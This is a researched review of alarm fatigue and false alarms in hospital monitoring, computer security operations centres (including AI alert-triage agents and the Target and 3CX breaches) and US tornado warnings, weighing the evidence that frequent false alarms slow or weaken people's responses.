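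The later result deserves more weight, because the association in the first study could easily have come from staffing or from differences between patients. But the later study doesn't rule out alarm fatigue. Its two-hour window would not show whether a nurse had grown used to alarms over several years, and it did not include intensive care, where the first study found the larger proportional slowdown.

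Data from three Swedish emergency departments suggest that staff confirm alarms slightly more slowly when alarms are more frequent, and that the delay depends on the type of alarm. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from two months, about 85% of which were technical, such as those for a faulty signal. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a severe alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a milder one. They took one second longer to confirm severe alarms for every 128 additional alarms an hour, and one second longer to confirm milder ones for every 4.8. Confirming an alarm only means acknowledging it on the monitor, so these times don't measure how soon anyone treated the patient.

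### Desensitisation, workload and triage

A nurse may be slow to respond to an alarm because repeated alarms no longer register with her or no longer feel urgent (desensitisation). She may notice the alarm but be busy with another patient (workload). Or she may have decided, from what she knows about the patient, that the alarm can wait (triage), which may be good practice.

Nurses' quick responses to the most serious alarms suggest that desensitisation isn't the only reason they answer others slowly. In Philadelphia they reached lethal-rhythm alarms in 1.2 minutes, and in Sweden large numbers of other alarms hardly delayed responses to severe ones. This evidence isn't conclusive, because serious alarms often have their own sound, which people may still notice after they have stopped noticing the rest.

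The evidence that workload affects responses to alarms is more direct. Nurses with one patient responded three times as fast as those with more than two. Johansson and colleagues interviewed 20 staff, some of whom said they ignored alarms when they were busy with other tasks or when several sounded at once. One nurse also mentioned "the boy who cried wolf", so loss of trust and loss of attention can occur in the same department.

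In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) tested the workload of 30 nurses and nursing assistants in a simulator, where they looked after three mannequins and had other tasks to do. Half the participants faced 18 alarms from a monitor with default settings. The other half faced 11 from a monitor tailored to the patient, which left out seven alarms that needed no action. The group with the tailored monitor answered 87% of alarms, compared with 69% in the default group, and rated their workload lower.

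This evidence that fewer alarms lead to better responses is weaker than it looks, because the percentages have different denominators. Participants with default settings answered about 12 alarms on average, and those with tailored settings answered nine or ten. Each group faced eight actionable alarms. Both groups could have answered all eight and skipped only unimportant ones, but we can't tell from the overall percentages whether they did.

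The best evidence for triage comes from a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit where each infant has a private room. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, monitored ten infants by camera for 2,369 hours, during which 5,967 critical alarms sounded. When no nurse was already in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for 26% of the alarms. Most problems had passed before anyone could have walked there, since the typical alarm for low oxygen lasted 10 seconds and the typical alarm for a slow heartbeat lasted 6.

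The odds that a nurse responded within 90 seconds were 47% higher for a slow-heartbeat alarm than for a low-oxygen alarm, and 65% lower for a ventilator alarm. The odds rose by 15% for every additional 20 seconds that the alarm lasted. Differences between the infants explained 30% of the variation. Nurses came less often to infants with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen alarms rarely required action, and more often to those with sepsis or another acute illness.

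Fifty-six nurses in the unit also answered a questionnaire. Only 23% said they went straight to the room after a critical alarm. The nurses generally looked at a handheld device, checked the infant's waveforms on another screen and considered the infant's history. Most thought critical alarms were clinically relevant, and as a group they did not feel they received more alarms than they could handle. Joshi and colleagues therefore warn against simply suppressing non-actionable alarms, because nurses in private-room units use them to keep track of infants they can't see.

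Nurses with at least a year's experience took twice as long to respond to alarms as newer colleagues, which could mean that they had learned which alarms mattered or that they had stopped noticing them. Bonafide's group favours a version of the first explanation, in which nurses judge intuitively how likely an alarm is to be life-threatening. The participants in Manzey's simulated chemical plant did something similar when they checked unreliable alarms against other data.

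Together, these studies suggest that workload and triage explain ordinary delays better than desensitisation does. But triage can still fail when something new goes wrong, because a nurse's knowledge of the patient is least useful then, and the first alarms of a new illness may look just like the harmless ones from the day before.

Sowan and colleagues surveyed all 39 nurses in a Texas intensive care unit, and 38 agreed that nuisance alarms reduce trust and lead staff to turn alarms off inappropriately. Nurses cannot triage an alarm once it is off. Only 19 agreed that an alarm for a life-threatening condition brought immediate action, though the survey measured opinions, not response times.

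### Overrides of drug-interaction alerts

Prescribing software has a similar problem. When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares it with the patient's other medicines and displays an alert if two of them could interact. The doctor must then change the order or override the alert. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, which include interaction alerts.

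An override can be the right decision. The patient may have taken both drugs safely for years, or the doctor may plan to watch for the interaction with blood tests. If 90% of alerts were unnecessary, a doctor who read every one carefully would override about 90%, and so might a doctor who clicked through most of them unread. Unlike the careful doctor, the careless one would override the alerts that mattered about as often as the rest. A high override rate is therefore good evidence that the software shows too many alerts, but weak evidence that doctors have stopped paying attention.

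### Deaths linked to alarms

Alarm fatigue became a public issue in the United States in 2010, after a patient died at a prestigious medical centre. Drew and colleagues recount that several low-heart-rate alarms occurred before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death.

Two national counts suggest that such deaths are not isolated. According to ECRI (2013), a patient-safety organisation, hospitals reported 98 alarm-related events to the Joint Commission between January 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths and 13 cases of permanent loss of function. *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) cites more than 560 alarm-related deaths over four years in a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database.

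Sources disagree even on the period the FDA count covers. *Joint Commission Issues Alert on Medical Device Alarm Safety*, from Becker's ASC, gives 566 deaths between January 2005 and June 2010, while The Hospitalist gives the same number for 2005 to 2008. The count works out to about 100 deaths a year over the longer period and about 140 over the shorter one.

Both counts probably miss many deaths. Reporting to the Joint Commission was voluntary, and its chief medical officer said its data might represent only a small portion of the true number, according to KFF Health News' *Sounding An Alarm On Alarms*.

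"Alarm-related" covers much more than fatigue. HCPLive's *Recommendations to Reduce Alarm Fatigue Issued by Joint Commission* lists the main contributing factors as absent or inadequate alarm systems, improper settings and alarms that staff could not hear everywhere. Bonafide and colleagues, by contrast, report that the Joint Commission named alarm fatigue as the most common factor. A patient who dies because the monitor had no suitable alarm did not die of alarm fatigue and may have needed more alarms. The counts show that alarm failures kill people, but not how many deaths result from too many alarms.

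### Fewer alarms and better outcomes

Hospitals can eliminate a large share of alarms fairly easily. Drew's hospital replaced its audible alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which needs no treatment, with a silent text message. It expected this to eliminate more than 4,000 audible alarms a month. Fernandes and colleagues cite studies in which a delay before notifying staff cut false alarms by 25% to 67%. Johansson and colleagues cite cuts of 9% to 50% in heart-related alarms from adjusting alarm limits and preparing the skin better before attaching electrodes.

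Like a higher threshold, a delay before an alarm sounds can reduce the number of alarms but risks a late response. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026), so a delay of just over 30 seconds would have silenced most of them. But Joshi and colleagues cite research that links spells of low oxygen longer than a minute in very premature infants with later death and disability. With that delay, a nurse would have less than 30 seconds to respond before a spell reached one minute.

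The right delay therefore depends on the danger. For ventricular tachycardia, Drew and colleagues calculated that a 10-second delay would have removed 85% of the true alarms but kept those for all 12 episodes that lasted 30 seconds or more. All 12 were life-threatening, so the researchers considered a 30-second delay too extreme.

Tailoring limits to each patient avoids some of this trade-off, but staff often don't do it. Sowan, Staggers and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, asked 30 intensive care nurses to carry out 40 common tasks on the monitors their units used. Most could adjust an ordinary blood-pressure limit, but half failed to set a lower limit for average blood pressure, and half could not troubleshoot a false ECG alarm. Drew and colleagues propose that the monitor should prompt the nurse to adjust the limits.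 It would have offered to raise the limit for the patient whose heart rate stayed above 130.

Better software could reduce false alarms without causing more misses by using information that monitors already collect. Reading all seven ECG leads is the simplest example. Fernandes and colleagues report that researchers have also tried filtering alarms with neural networks and other machine-learning methods. Their own system estimates the probability that an alarm is false, using factors such as the age of the electrodes and whether the patient has just moved. It can show staff this estimate but doesn't suppress alarms. This resembles giving a probability with a weather warning, which helped in the road-salting experiment. However, they tested the system only on a simulated ward of four patients.

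Training has had modest results. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (2021), a before-and-after study, intensive care nurses checked and dealt with 47% of alarms after receiving a manual, up from 39%.

None of these results shows that fewer patients died or suffered harm. One study that Drew and colleagues cite found that lengthening an alarm delay from 5 to 15 seconds could remove 70% of alarms, but it only replayed old recordings and had no data on how the delay would affect patients. The critical-care nurses' association AACN summarized a review of 30 years of research in its *AJCC Article* (2018), which calls for more rigorous trials of ways to reduce alarms.

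Such trials would have to be large. In Drew's hospital, 17 of the 461 patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest during the month. Even if a remedy prevented a quarter of arrests, which would be a remarkable success, a trial would need nearly 6,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Filling both groups would take about two years of admissions to all five units, whereas a drop in the number of alarms would be obvious within days.

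## Alert fatigue in computer security teams

Security software on a large computer network can raise tens of thousands of alerts a day, compared with the few hundred alarms a nurse may hear. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that responds to these alerts and watches an organisation's computers for signs of intrusion. Some organisations run their own SOC and others hire an outside company.

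### From alert to decision

Some detection tools search network traffic for patterns that match known attacks, while others watch individual computers for malware. Most security operations centers (SOCs) feed these tools' alerts and ordinary activity logs into a central system (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022, *99% False Positives*). The system links related records, so it can raise a single alarm when several tools flag the same machine.

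A first-line analyst investigates an alert, then closes it or escalates it to more experienced colleagues. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe the usual steps at a university security operations centre where two researchers worked shifts for 14 months. The analyst looks up the reputation of the outside address, finds which internal machine contacted it, and traces that machine to its owner. Analysts spend most of the time copying details between systems and little of it judging the alert. A closed alert might never be checked again, so a wrong closure can leave an attacker free to continue.

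### How many alerts go unread

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115.6 million network alerts raised between 2018 and 2022 at the security operations centre of a supercomputing facility in Illinois. In the last 20 months of that period, the facility's tools raised about 25,000 alerts a day. Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of them, which left about 13,764 a day for a team of nine.

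The share of alerts that a team can read is the time it has divided by the time it needs. Analysts at the university SOC estimated that most tickets took 8 to 20 minutes by hand. At 10 minutes each, an analyst who did nothing else for eight hours would finish 48. If all nine people at the supercomputing centre worked such a shift every day, they would read

(9 × 480 minutes) / (13,764 × 10 minutes) ≈ 3%

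of the alerts and leave 97% unread. Reading them all would take 287 analysts, or would give the nine analysts 19 seconds per alert.

One attack can set off many alerts, so a team that leaves 97% of its alerts unread doesn't necessarily miss 97% of attacks. In November 2021, an intruder entered one of the centre's servers through an account with no password and used it to attack other machines, which set off 1,101 alerts. An analyst needed to notice only one of them, but nobody blocked the server until 7:11 a.m., more than three hours after the first alert at 3:44.

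The break-in itself triggered no alert. Of the 11 successful attacks in the four years of data, four could not be detected from network alerts.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 staff of security operations centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. Their paper's title comes from a lead analyst who said that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". This was an impression, and survey respondents' estimates varied. One said that 1 alert in 100 was a real threat, while another said 50 in 200.

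When the researchers asked what "false positive" meant, they learned that many of these alarms were correct. Analysts called them "benign triggers" because the tool had detected what it was designed to detect, but the activity was legitimate. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java will sound constantly at a company that knowingly still uses them. Other alarms were wrong. One rule looked for the words "drop table", a command that attackers use to delete data, and sounded whenever a shop sold a piece of furniture by that name.

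Yang and colleagues later measured how common each kind was, using 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022.

| What set off the alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

At least three-quarters of the alerts were therefore true, but most of them required no action. As in hospitals, better detection would not remove them. The SOC instead needs local knowledge, such as which companies its client does business with or which days its staff work.

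The interviews also contain signs of disbelief. Analysts said they had little respect for alerts that came without a reason, and more for rules they had written themselves. Staff at outside companies said they escalated doubtful alerts to clients because they were afraid of missing something, which leaves the clients to deal with the false alarms.

Analysts often judge alerts well without being able to say why. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 security operations centre (SOC) staff judged real alarms from their own centre correctly in 83% of cases but could rarely justify their decisions correctly.

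### Target, 2013

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards and the personal information of up to 70 million customers from the American retailer Target. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report, reconstructs the theft from press accounts and expert analyses.

By 30 November, the attackers had malware on most of Target's tills. That day they installed another program to send the card numbers out, and a detection product from the security company FireEye raised an urgent alert. It raised more alerts when the attackers updated the program on 2 and 3 December. Target's antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November. The stolen data began to leave on 2 December, so staff had about two days after the first FireEye alert to stop the theft. Target learned of the theft on 12 December,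 from the Department of Justice.

According to Alahmadi and colleagues, Target's SOC in Bangalore noticed the alarm and escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. Overload alone therefore doesn't explain the failure. The Senate staff suggest that employees might have taken the alarm for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. Its generic name, "malware.binary", gave them little reason to treat it as special. Target's security team had also not allowed the FireEye software to delete malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues say this precaution is common among SOCs that distrust their tools.

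The response broke down at the handover between the two teams, and distrust is a likely reason. But the Senate report does not give the number of alerts that reached Minneapolis or the number that were false. Unclear responsibility for following up an escalated alert could also explain the breakdown.

### 3CX, 2023

3CX makes an app for phone calls over the internet and says that more than 600,000 companies use it. In March 2023, customers were installing a version that contained malicious code inserted by attackers. BleepingComputer's *Hackers compromise 3CX desktop app in a supply chain attack* (2023) confirmed that this version carried 3CX's genuine digital signature.

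On 22 March, a customer wrote on 3CX's forum that a product from the security firm SentinelOne was flagging the company's app, and asked whether others were seeing the same. Support staff described it as a potential false positive. *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious* (Goodin, 2023) reports that the support team knew about the detections for a week without acting. Another security firm, CrowdStrike, made the attack public on 29 March.

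3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, told The Register that the company had not ignored the alerts. He said it checked its app twice, a few days apart, on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, and found nothing either time (quoted in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive*, 2023). He added that such alerts were not unusual for internet phone apps.

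Distrust explains this case better than overload does. Earlier false alarms made an innocent explanation seem likely, and 3CX had little reason to suspect its own signed software. The alert had not been overlooked, since customers and staff were discussing it.

3CX did look for corroboration, but a clean antivirus scan was only weak evidence against the alert. SentinelOne had detected suspicious behaviour, whereas antivirus scans of a file rely heavily on recognising known malware and can easily miss something new. 3CX could have asked SentinelOne what the app had done to trigger the alert.

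Responsibility was also divided, because customers looked to the supplier for an answer, and the supplier had not found the attack itself. Some customers may have been tempted to tell their security software to ignore the app. Elastic, another security company, warned against this after the disclosure because an exception would also silence later alerts.

### AI systems that sort alerts

Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe an early system that learned from analysts' past decisions. They report that over six months at the security company Sophos, where two of them worked, it closed 61% of about 3.1 million alerts, with a false negative rate of 1.36%. If this rate is the share of alerts worth investigating that the system closed, and if such alerts were as common as in the researchers' earlier data (13%), it wrongly closed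 about 5,700. The researchers judged the system against analysts' own decisions, so an attack that analysts habitually dismissed would not count as a miss.

Newer systems use large language models, and many can search the logs before deciding. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common designs and its own new design on 1,247 alerts from recorded network activity. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an Amazon Web Services agent on 794 staged cases. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) used a simulated network, and *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) includes a small test of GPT-5, a 2025 model.

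| Test | Attacks or attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Tsegai and colleagues, best of five common designs | 40.4% | Almost none |
| Tsegai and colleagues, new design | 3.1% | About 1% |
| Begimher and colleagues | 2.9% | 26.6% |
| Canale | 31–44% | About 10% |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5 | 3 of 55 | 0 of 80 |

The Amazon agent compares well with people. Begimher and colleagues estimate that experienced analysts catch 85–90% of attacks and correctly dismiss 70–80% of harmless alerts, though that estimate comes from everyday operations, not the same cases. But most of the staged cases were attacks, whereas nearly all alerts at the supercomputing centre needed no action. Escalating 26.6% of those would still leave about 3,700 a day to review. At 10 minutes each, that would occupy 76 analysts.

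The five common designs tended to close an alert when their searches found nothing, although an empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place. After empty searches, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking a model to review its own decisions made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. In the new design, a separate agent challenges each proposed decision, and another requires stronger evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it.

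However, the new design achieved its low miss rate on an easy test. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules that produced no harmless alerts in the sample. Escalating only the alerts from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, whereas the new design missed seven. The test shows that the common designs can fail badly even on simple cases, but it does not show that the new design would recognise an unfamiliar attack.

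### Whether analysts keep checking

People who work with a usually reliable system may accept its mistakes, a tendency called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewing an AI's suggestions were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a SOC where analysts at first verified everything an AI assistant suggested, but as their trust grew, they stepped in only when they thought it necessary.

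Checking the alerts an AI has closed is particularly unrewarding when attacks are rare. If 1 in 10,000 of those alerts is a real attack, an analyst who rechecked 48 a day would find one mistake about every 208 working days.

Banstola and colleagues watched analysts at the university SOC come to trust their AI "Companion", which gathered evidence and drafted reports while the analysts made the decisions. Six analysts used it on 108 tickets and kept at least part of its text in 98. Its most frequent users estimated that it saved them 30% to 50% of their time, and one eventually said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

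The analysts questioned the drafts and changed the verdict on 36 tickets, a third of the total, which the researchers found reassuring. But 34 of the changes made the verdict less alarming. The analysts softened eight of the Companion's 30 "malicious" verdicts and accepted all 38 of its "benign" ones. Those 38 may all have been right, but nobody checked them independently. The study therefore can't show whether analysts would catch an attack that the AI had called harmless, which is the mistake most likely to let an intruder through.

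### Attackers who adapt

Attackers can learn which alerts a security operations center (SOC) tends to ignore. If analysts routinely dismiss one type, attackers have a reason to make their activity look like whatever triggers it, and alerts of that type become more likely to indicate a real attack. A long record of false alarms is therefore less reassuring in computer security than in weather forecasting, since a hurricane doesn't change course when people stop believing forecasts.

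Attackers can also set off many alerts to hide an important one, or act when few analysts are on duty. At the supercomputing centre, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, and analysts discovered most attacks during the working day. Yang and colleagues found no evidence that attackers chose these times deliberately, and time zone differences could explain the pattern.

Even failed attempts to break in can be useful warnings. About a month before the November 2021 break-in, the same intruder scanned at least 175 of the centre's machines and set off five alerts, which were easy to overlook among thousands of similar ones. A SOC that can't read every alert could regularly check a random sample of those it normally dismisses, because attackers can't predict which ones it will read.

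## What counts as a false alarm, and whether false tornado warnings cost lives

Security analysts used "false positive" both for alarms that were wrong and for correct alarms about harmless activity. Public warnings cause similar confusion, because there are several reasons a disaster might not follow a warning, and only some are the fault of whoever issued it.

| What happened after the warning | Is it a false alarm? | Is it evidence against the source? |
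|---|---|---|
| Nothing occurred | Yes | Some, depending on how certain the warning sounded |
| The event occurred but missed the person warned | No, it is a near miss | No |
| The event was weaker than forecast | Only if the warning specified a strength | Some, about its estimates of strength |
| The source correctly gave a low probability, and no event occurred | Yes | Almost none from a single case |
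| Precautions prevented the harm | No | No |
| Someone sent the message by mistake | Yes | None about its forecasts, but some about its procedures |

A warning of a low-probability event, like the 5% chance of a wolf in Spartz's example, can be a false alarm without being an error. US tornado warnings don't state a probability, so residents can't tell a weakly supported warning from a strong one. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments in which people who saw probabilities understood the chance of a tornado better, and trusted the warning more, than people who saw only the outline of the warned area.

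Prevented disasters are the hardest to classify. The best-known example is the year-2000 computer bug. Many programs stored the year as two digits, and engineers warned that these programs would read "00" as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting or replacing software. Few serious failures followed, which could mean either that the repairs worked or that the engineers had exaggerated, as many people concluded.

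To tell the two apart, we would need to know what would have happened without the repairs. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy started late and spent much less, yet had few serious failures. This suggests some of the spending was unnecessary, but it doesn't show that the danger was imaginary, because those countries also used software that suppliers elsewhere had already corrected. The bug was a real danger that people largely removed, but nobody knows how large a disaster they avoided.

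Taking shelter can save a family but can't prevent a tornado, so inspectors can check after a warning whether one occurred.

### How the weather service scores a warning

The US National Weather Service issues about 2,900 tornado warnings a year, according to *Severe weather warnings for tornadoes*, a data page from its parent agency, NOAA. Each warning covers a stated area for a stated time. If a tornado touches down there during that time, the warning is a hit. It is a false alarm if the tornado touches down elsewhere or at another time, or if the service can't confirm that there was one (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019, *Cry Wolf Effect?*).

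In *False Alarms and Close Calls*, Barnes and colleagues (2007) proposed a less rigid model that places warnings on a continuum, with close calls between hits and false alarms. On such a scale, a warning would score better if a tornado touched down a mile outside the warned area than if the sky stayed clear. The official scores are the same in both cases.

Until October 2007, the service issued tornado warnings for whole counties. The typical county struck by a tornado covers about 1,000 square miles, while the average tornado damages 0.3 square miles (Sutter and Simmons 2010, *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes*). Even when a tornado struck a warned county, a given house there had only about a 1 in 3,300 chance of being in its path.

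The service now draws a polygon around the storm's likely track, which reduced the warned area by 70% to 75% in tests. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimated that Americans had spent 234 million person-hours a year under county warnings, and that polygons would save more than 160 million of them. When a tornado occurs, a house inside the polygon still has only about one chance in 900 of being hit, so nearly everyone under a successful warning has a near miss.

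The service also changed how it scores detection. It used to count a tornado as detected even if the warning came after touchdown. It now divides each tornado into one-minute segments and scores the share that had a warning, so a ten-minute tornado with a warning for only its last six minutes scores 60%. The official lead time is an average over the same segments. If forecasters issue a warning five minutes before a ten-minute tornado begins, the official lead time is 9.5 minutes, though the first people in its path had only five.

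In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Brooks and Correia (2018) avoided this problem by applying the same definitions to every year from 1986 to 2016. They found little or no change in detection or lead time when the National Weather Service switched to polygon warnings. In 2016, half of all tornadoes had a warning before touchdown, and another 14% received one while they were on the ground.

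The National Weather Service's current goals for tornado warnings are a false alarm ratio of at most 71%, a detection rate of at least 72% and an average lead time of at least 13 minutes. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) found that the service had met its false alarm goal in nine of the last 12 years but had consistently missed its detection and lead time goals. A ratio of about 70% means roughly 2,000 tornado warnings a year are false alarms.

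### What residents call a false alarm

The weather service has no system for telling the public that a warning was false, or why, so residents have to judge from what they saw and heard. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone between 2008 and 2010, each within about a month of one of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings, and asked them to describe a false alarm.

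| Respondents' description of a false alarm | Share |
|---|---|
| A reasonable warning that did not come true | 41.1% |
| A warning given without good cause | 35.2% |
| Did not know, or gave no meaningful answer | 8.5% |
| A test or malfunction of the warning system | 6.8% |
| Nothing happened, with no further explanation | 6.1% |
| There is no such thing | 2.3% |

Most respondents cared whether the warning had been justified. Some in the second group thought a spotter had made a mistake, and a few thought forecasters had lied. In official scoring, however, a warning based on strong rotation on the radar and one based on a spotter's mistake both count as false alarms if no tornado follows.

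Residents also think false alarms are much rarer than they are. When Trainor's team asked respondents to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, 65% chose 1 or 2, though most of their areas had official false alarm ratios above 50%. In Lim and colleagues' survey of southeastern states, respondents guessed 39% on average, while the official ratios for their counties averaged 87% to 88%.

Neither study established why people's estimates are so low. Warnings may seem right because a warned storm often brings wind and hail even when it produces no tornado. Whatever the reason, the low estimates are a problem for the cry-wolf hypothesis, because people can hardly lose faith in warnings over false alarms they haven't noticed.

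### Deaths where false alarms are common

Barnes and colleagues wrote in 2007 that evidence for a cry-wolf effect in natural hazards "has not been forthcoming". The most important evidence since then comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which tested whether US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in places with higher false alarm ratios, other things being equal.

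The study found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where the local false alarm ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, depending on how the study defined "local" and the period over which it counted false alarms. The national false alarm ratio fell during the years studied, and the study estimated that this reduced deaths by 4% to 11% and injuries by 4% to 13%.

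Their 2010 chapter explains the method in more detail. It covers 20,605 tornadoes and uses the false alarm ratio in the state over the 12 months before each one. The model for deaths assumes that the number killed by a tornado follows a Poisson distribution, which suits counts that are usually zero. The expected number of deaths, λ, depends on the tornado's characteristics x₁, x₂ and so on:

ln λ = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

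These characteristics include the tornado's strength, path length, time of day and month, as well as the housing, population, income, age and education of the counties it crossed. The model also allows for differences between years. Each coefficient β measures the effect of one characteristic with the others held constant. For the false alarm ratio, β was 0.784 and one standard deviation was 0.117, or 11.7 percentage points. Raising the ratio by that amount multiplies expected deaths by

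e^(0.784 × 0.117) ≈ 1.10,

an increase of 10%. The corresponding figure for injuries was 9%. Both are slightly below the ranges in the 2009 article.

Tornadoes killed about 59 Americans a year between 1996 and 2006. If the false alarm ratio rose by one standard deviation everywhere and deaths rose by 12% to 29% as a result, 7 to 17 more people would die each year. Other risks are larger. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of mobile homes was associated with 36% more deaths, and an overnight tornado was nearly two and a half times as deadly as a similar one in the early afternoon.

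The estimate for false alarms is also imprecise. The standard error in the 2010 chapter implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19% more deaths. Only 347 of the tornadoes killed anyone, and 41 of those caused half of all the deaths. A few violent storms in states with many false alarms could therefore strongly influence the result.

In the same research, warnings issued 6 to 10 minutes ahead were associated with 51% fewer deaths than no warning, but warnings issued 16 to 20 minutes ahead were associated with 57% more. Sutter and Simmons suspect that the increase is an anomaly caused by a handful of very deadly tornadoes. One of these killed 30 people in Saragosa, Texas, in 1987. The official lead time was 22 minutes, but many residents watched Spanish-language television networks that did not broadcast the warning.

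The false alarm result could be misleading in a similar way. The model adjusts for many local conditions, but it still relies partly on differences between states. A state with patchy radar coverage may have both more false alarms and less useful warnings, so more people could die there even if nobody had stopped believing the forecasters. Researchers can't use casualty records to distinguish these explanations, because the records don't show who heard a warning or what they did.

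### Whether people respond less

Three surveys asked people about their responses directly. Two of them support a false alarm effect, and the third does not.

In a large regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015, *False Alarms and Missed Events*) found that people who thought their warning system made more errors trusted the weather service less. People with less trust were also less likely to say they would take protective action in a hypothetical warning. Comparison with official records showed that people's impressions of accuracy partly reflected how accurate warnings had been where they lived. The cry-wolf hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the survey measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. The study also covered missed events, so the loss of trust wasn't due to false alarms alone.

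Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done in a recent event. Fewer people had acted in counties with higher official false alarm ratios. The study's coefficients imply that a ten-percentage-point increase in the ratio lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%. But the official ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, once the researchers adjusted for other factors, and those beliefs did not predict whether people acted. So if false alarms did reduce sheltering, it wasn't because residents thought they were common.

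False alarms could also weaken responses to warnings in other ways. Someone who has taken shelter for several false alarms might gradually stop doing so without forming an opinion about the weather service. Local officials and broadcasters, who hear many more warnings than any household, might also pass them on with less urgency. Trainor's survey can't test either idea.

Differences between the storms might also explain its main result. Trainor's team averaged each county's false alarm ratio over three years, including the year of the event. Two of the 17 events were false alarms, which raised the ratio in those counties and also gave residents less reason to shelter. Others were tornadoes strong enough to destroy houses, and the model did not adjust for their strength. With so few events, these differences could easily look like an effect of past false alarms. Only 11% of the households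 in the sample took part, so the respondents may not have been typical.

Lim and colleagues had a larger sample of about 4,000 usable answers from online surveys in 12 southeastern states in 2016. They compared each county's official record from 2011 to 2016 with whether people recalled acting on a tornado watch or warning. Neither the county's official false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted protective action.

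Lim's survey seems to have had enough respondents to detect an effect as large as the one in Trainor's study. Its results imply, at the usual 95% confidence level, that ten extra percentage points lowered the odds of action by no more than about 6%, compared with 18% in Trainor's study. However, Lim's respondents could describe a tornado from long ago, when the county's record may have been different, and people often misremember what they did. Both errors tend to hide a real effect.

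Lim's team also found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. Each extra percentage point in their estimate went with about 0.8% higher odds of acting. It seems more likely that people remember false alarms because they took shelter for nothing than that believing in false alarms makes them take shelter. A single survey can't show which came first, and this limits any study that relates perceived false alarms to behaviour. Lim and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Jauernic and Van Den Broeke that found the opposite pattern, with less sheltering among people who perceived more false alarms.

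When the surveys asked how people would react to a false alarm, about 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, 44% that they would be more critical of future warnings, and 55% that they would look for more information before deciding. These answers are compatible, because someone can take warnings seriously and still want to check them, as students in the simulated chemical plant did. But a tornado warning may leave only a few minutes for checking.

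In explaining why they had not acted, 459 respondents said they had not believed the alert was accurate, and 1,341 said they had not believed the storm was a threat. The second answer may simply mean they expected the tornado to miss them, which is usually correct.

### People with nowhere to go

More recently, Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022) questioned whether failing to shelter shows that people disbelieve a warning. For *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, they interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that struck southern Georgia on 22 January 2017 and killed 16 people, 11 of them in two manufactured-home parks. The local forecast office issued more than 25 tornado warnings that day, so the area seemed a likely place to find people who had stopped paying attention to warnings.

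The survivors followed the threat as it developed and tried to work out what it meant for them. Many did not take shelter because they had nowhere safe to go, and neither park had a storm shelter.

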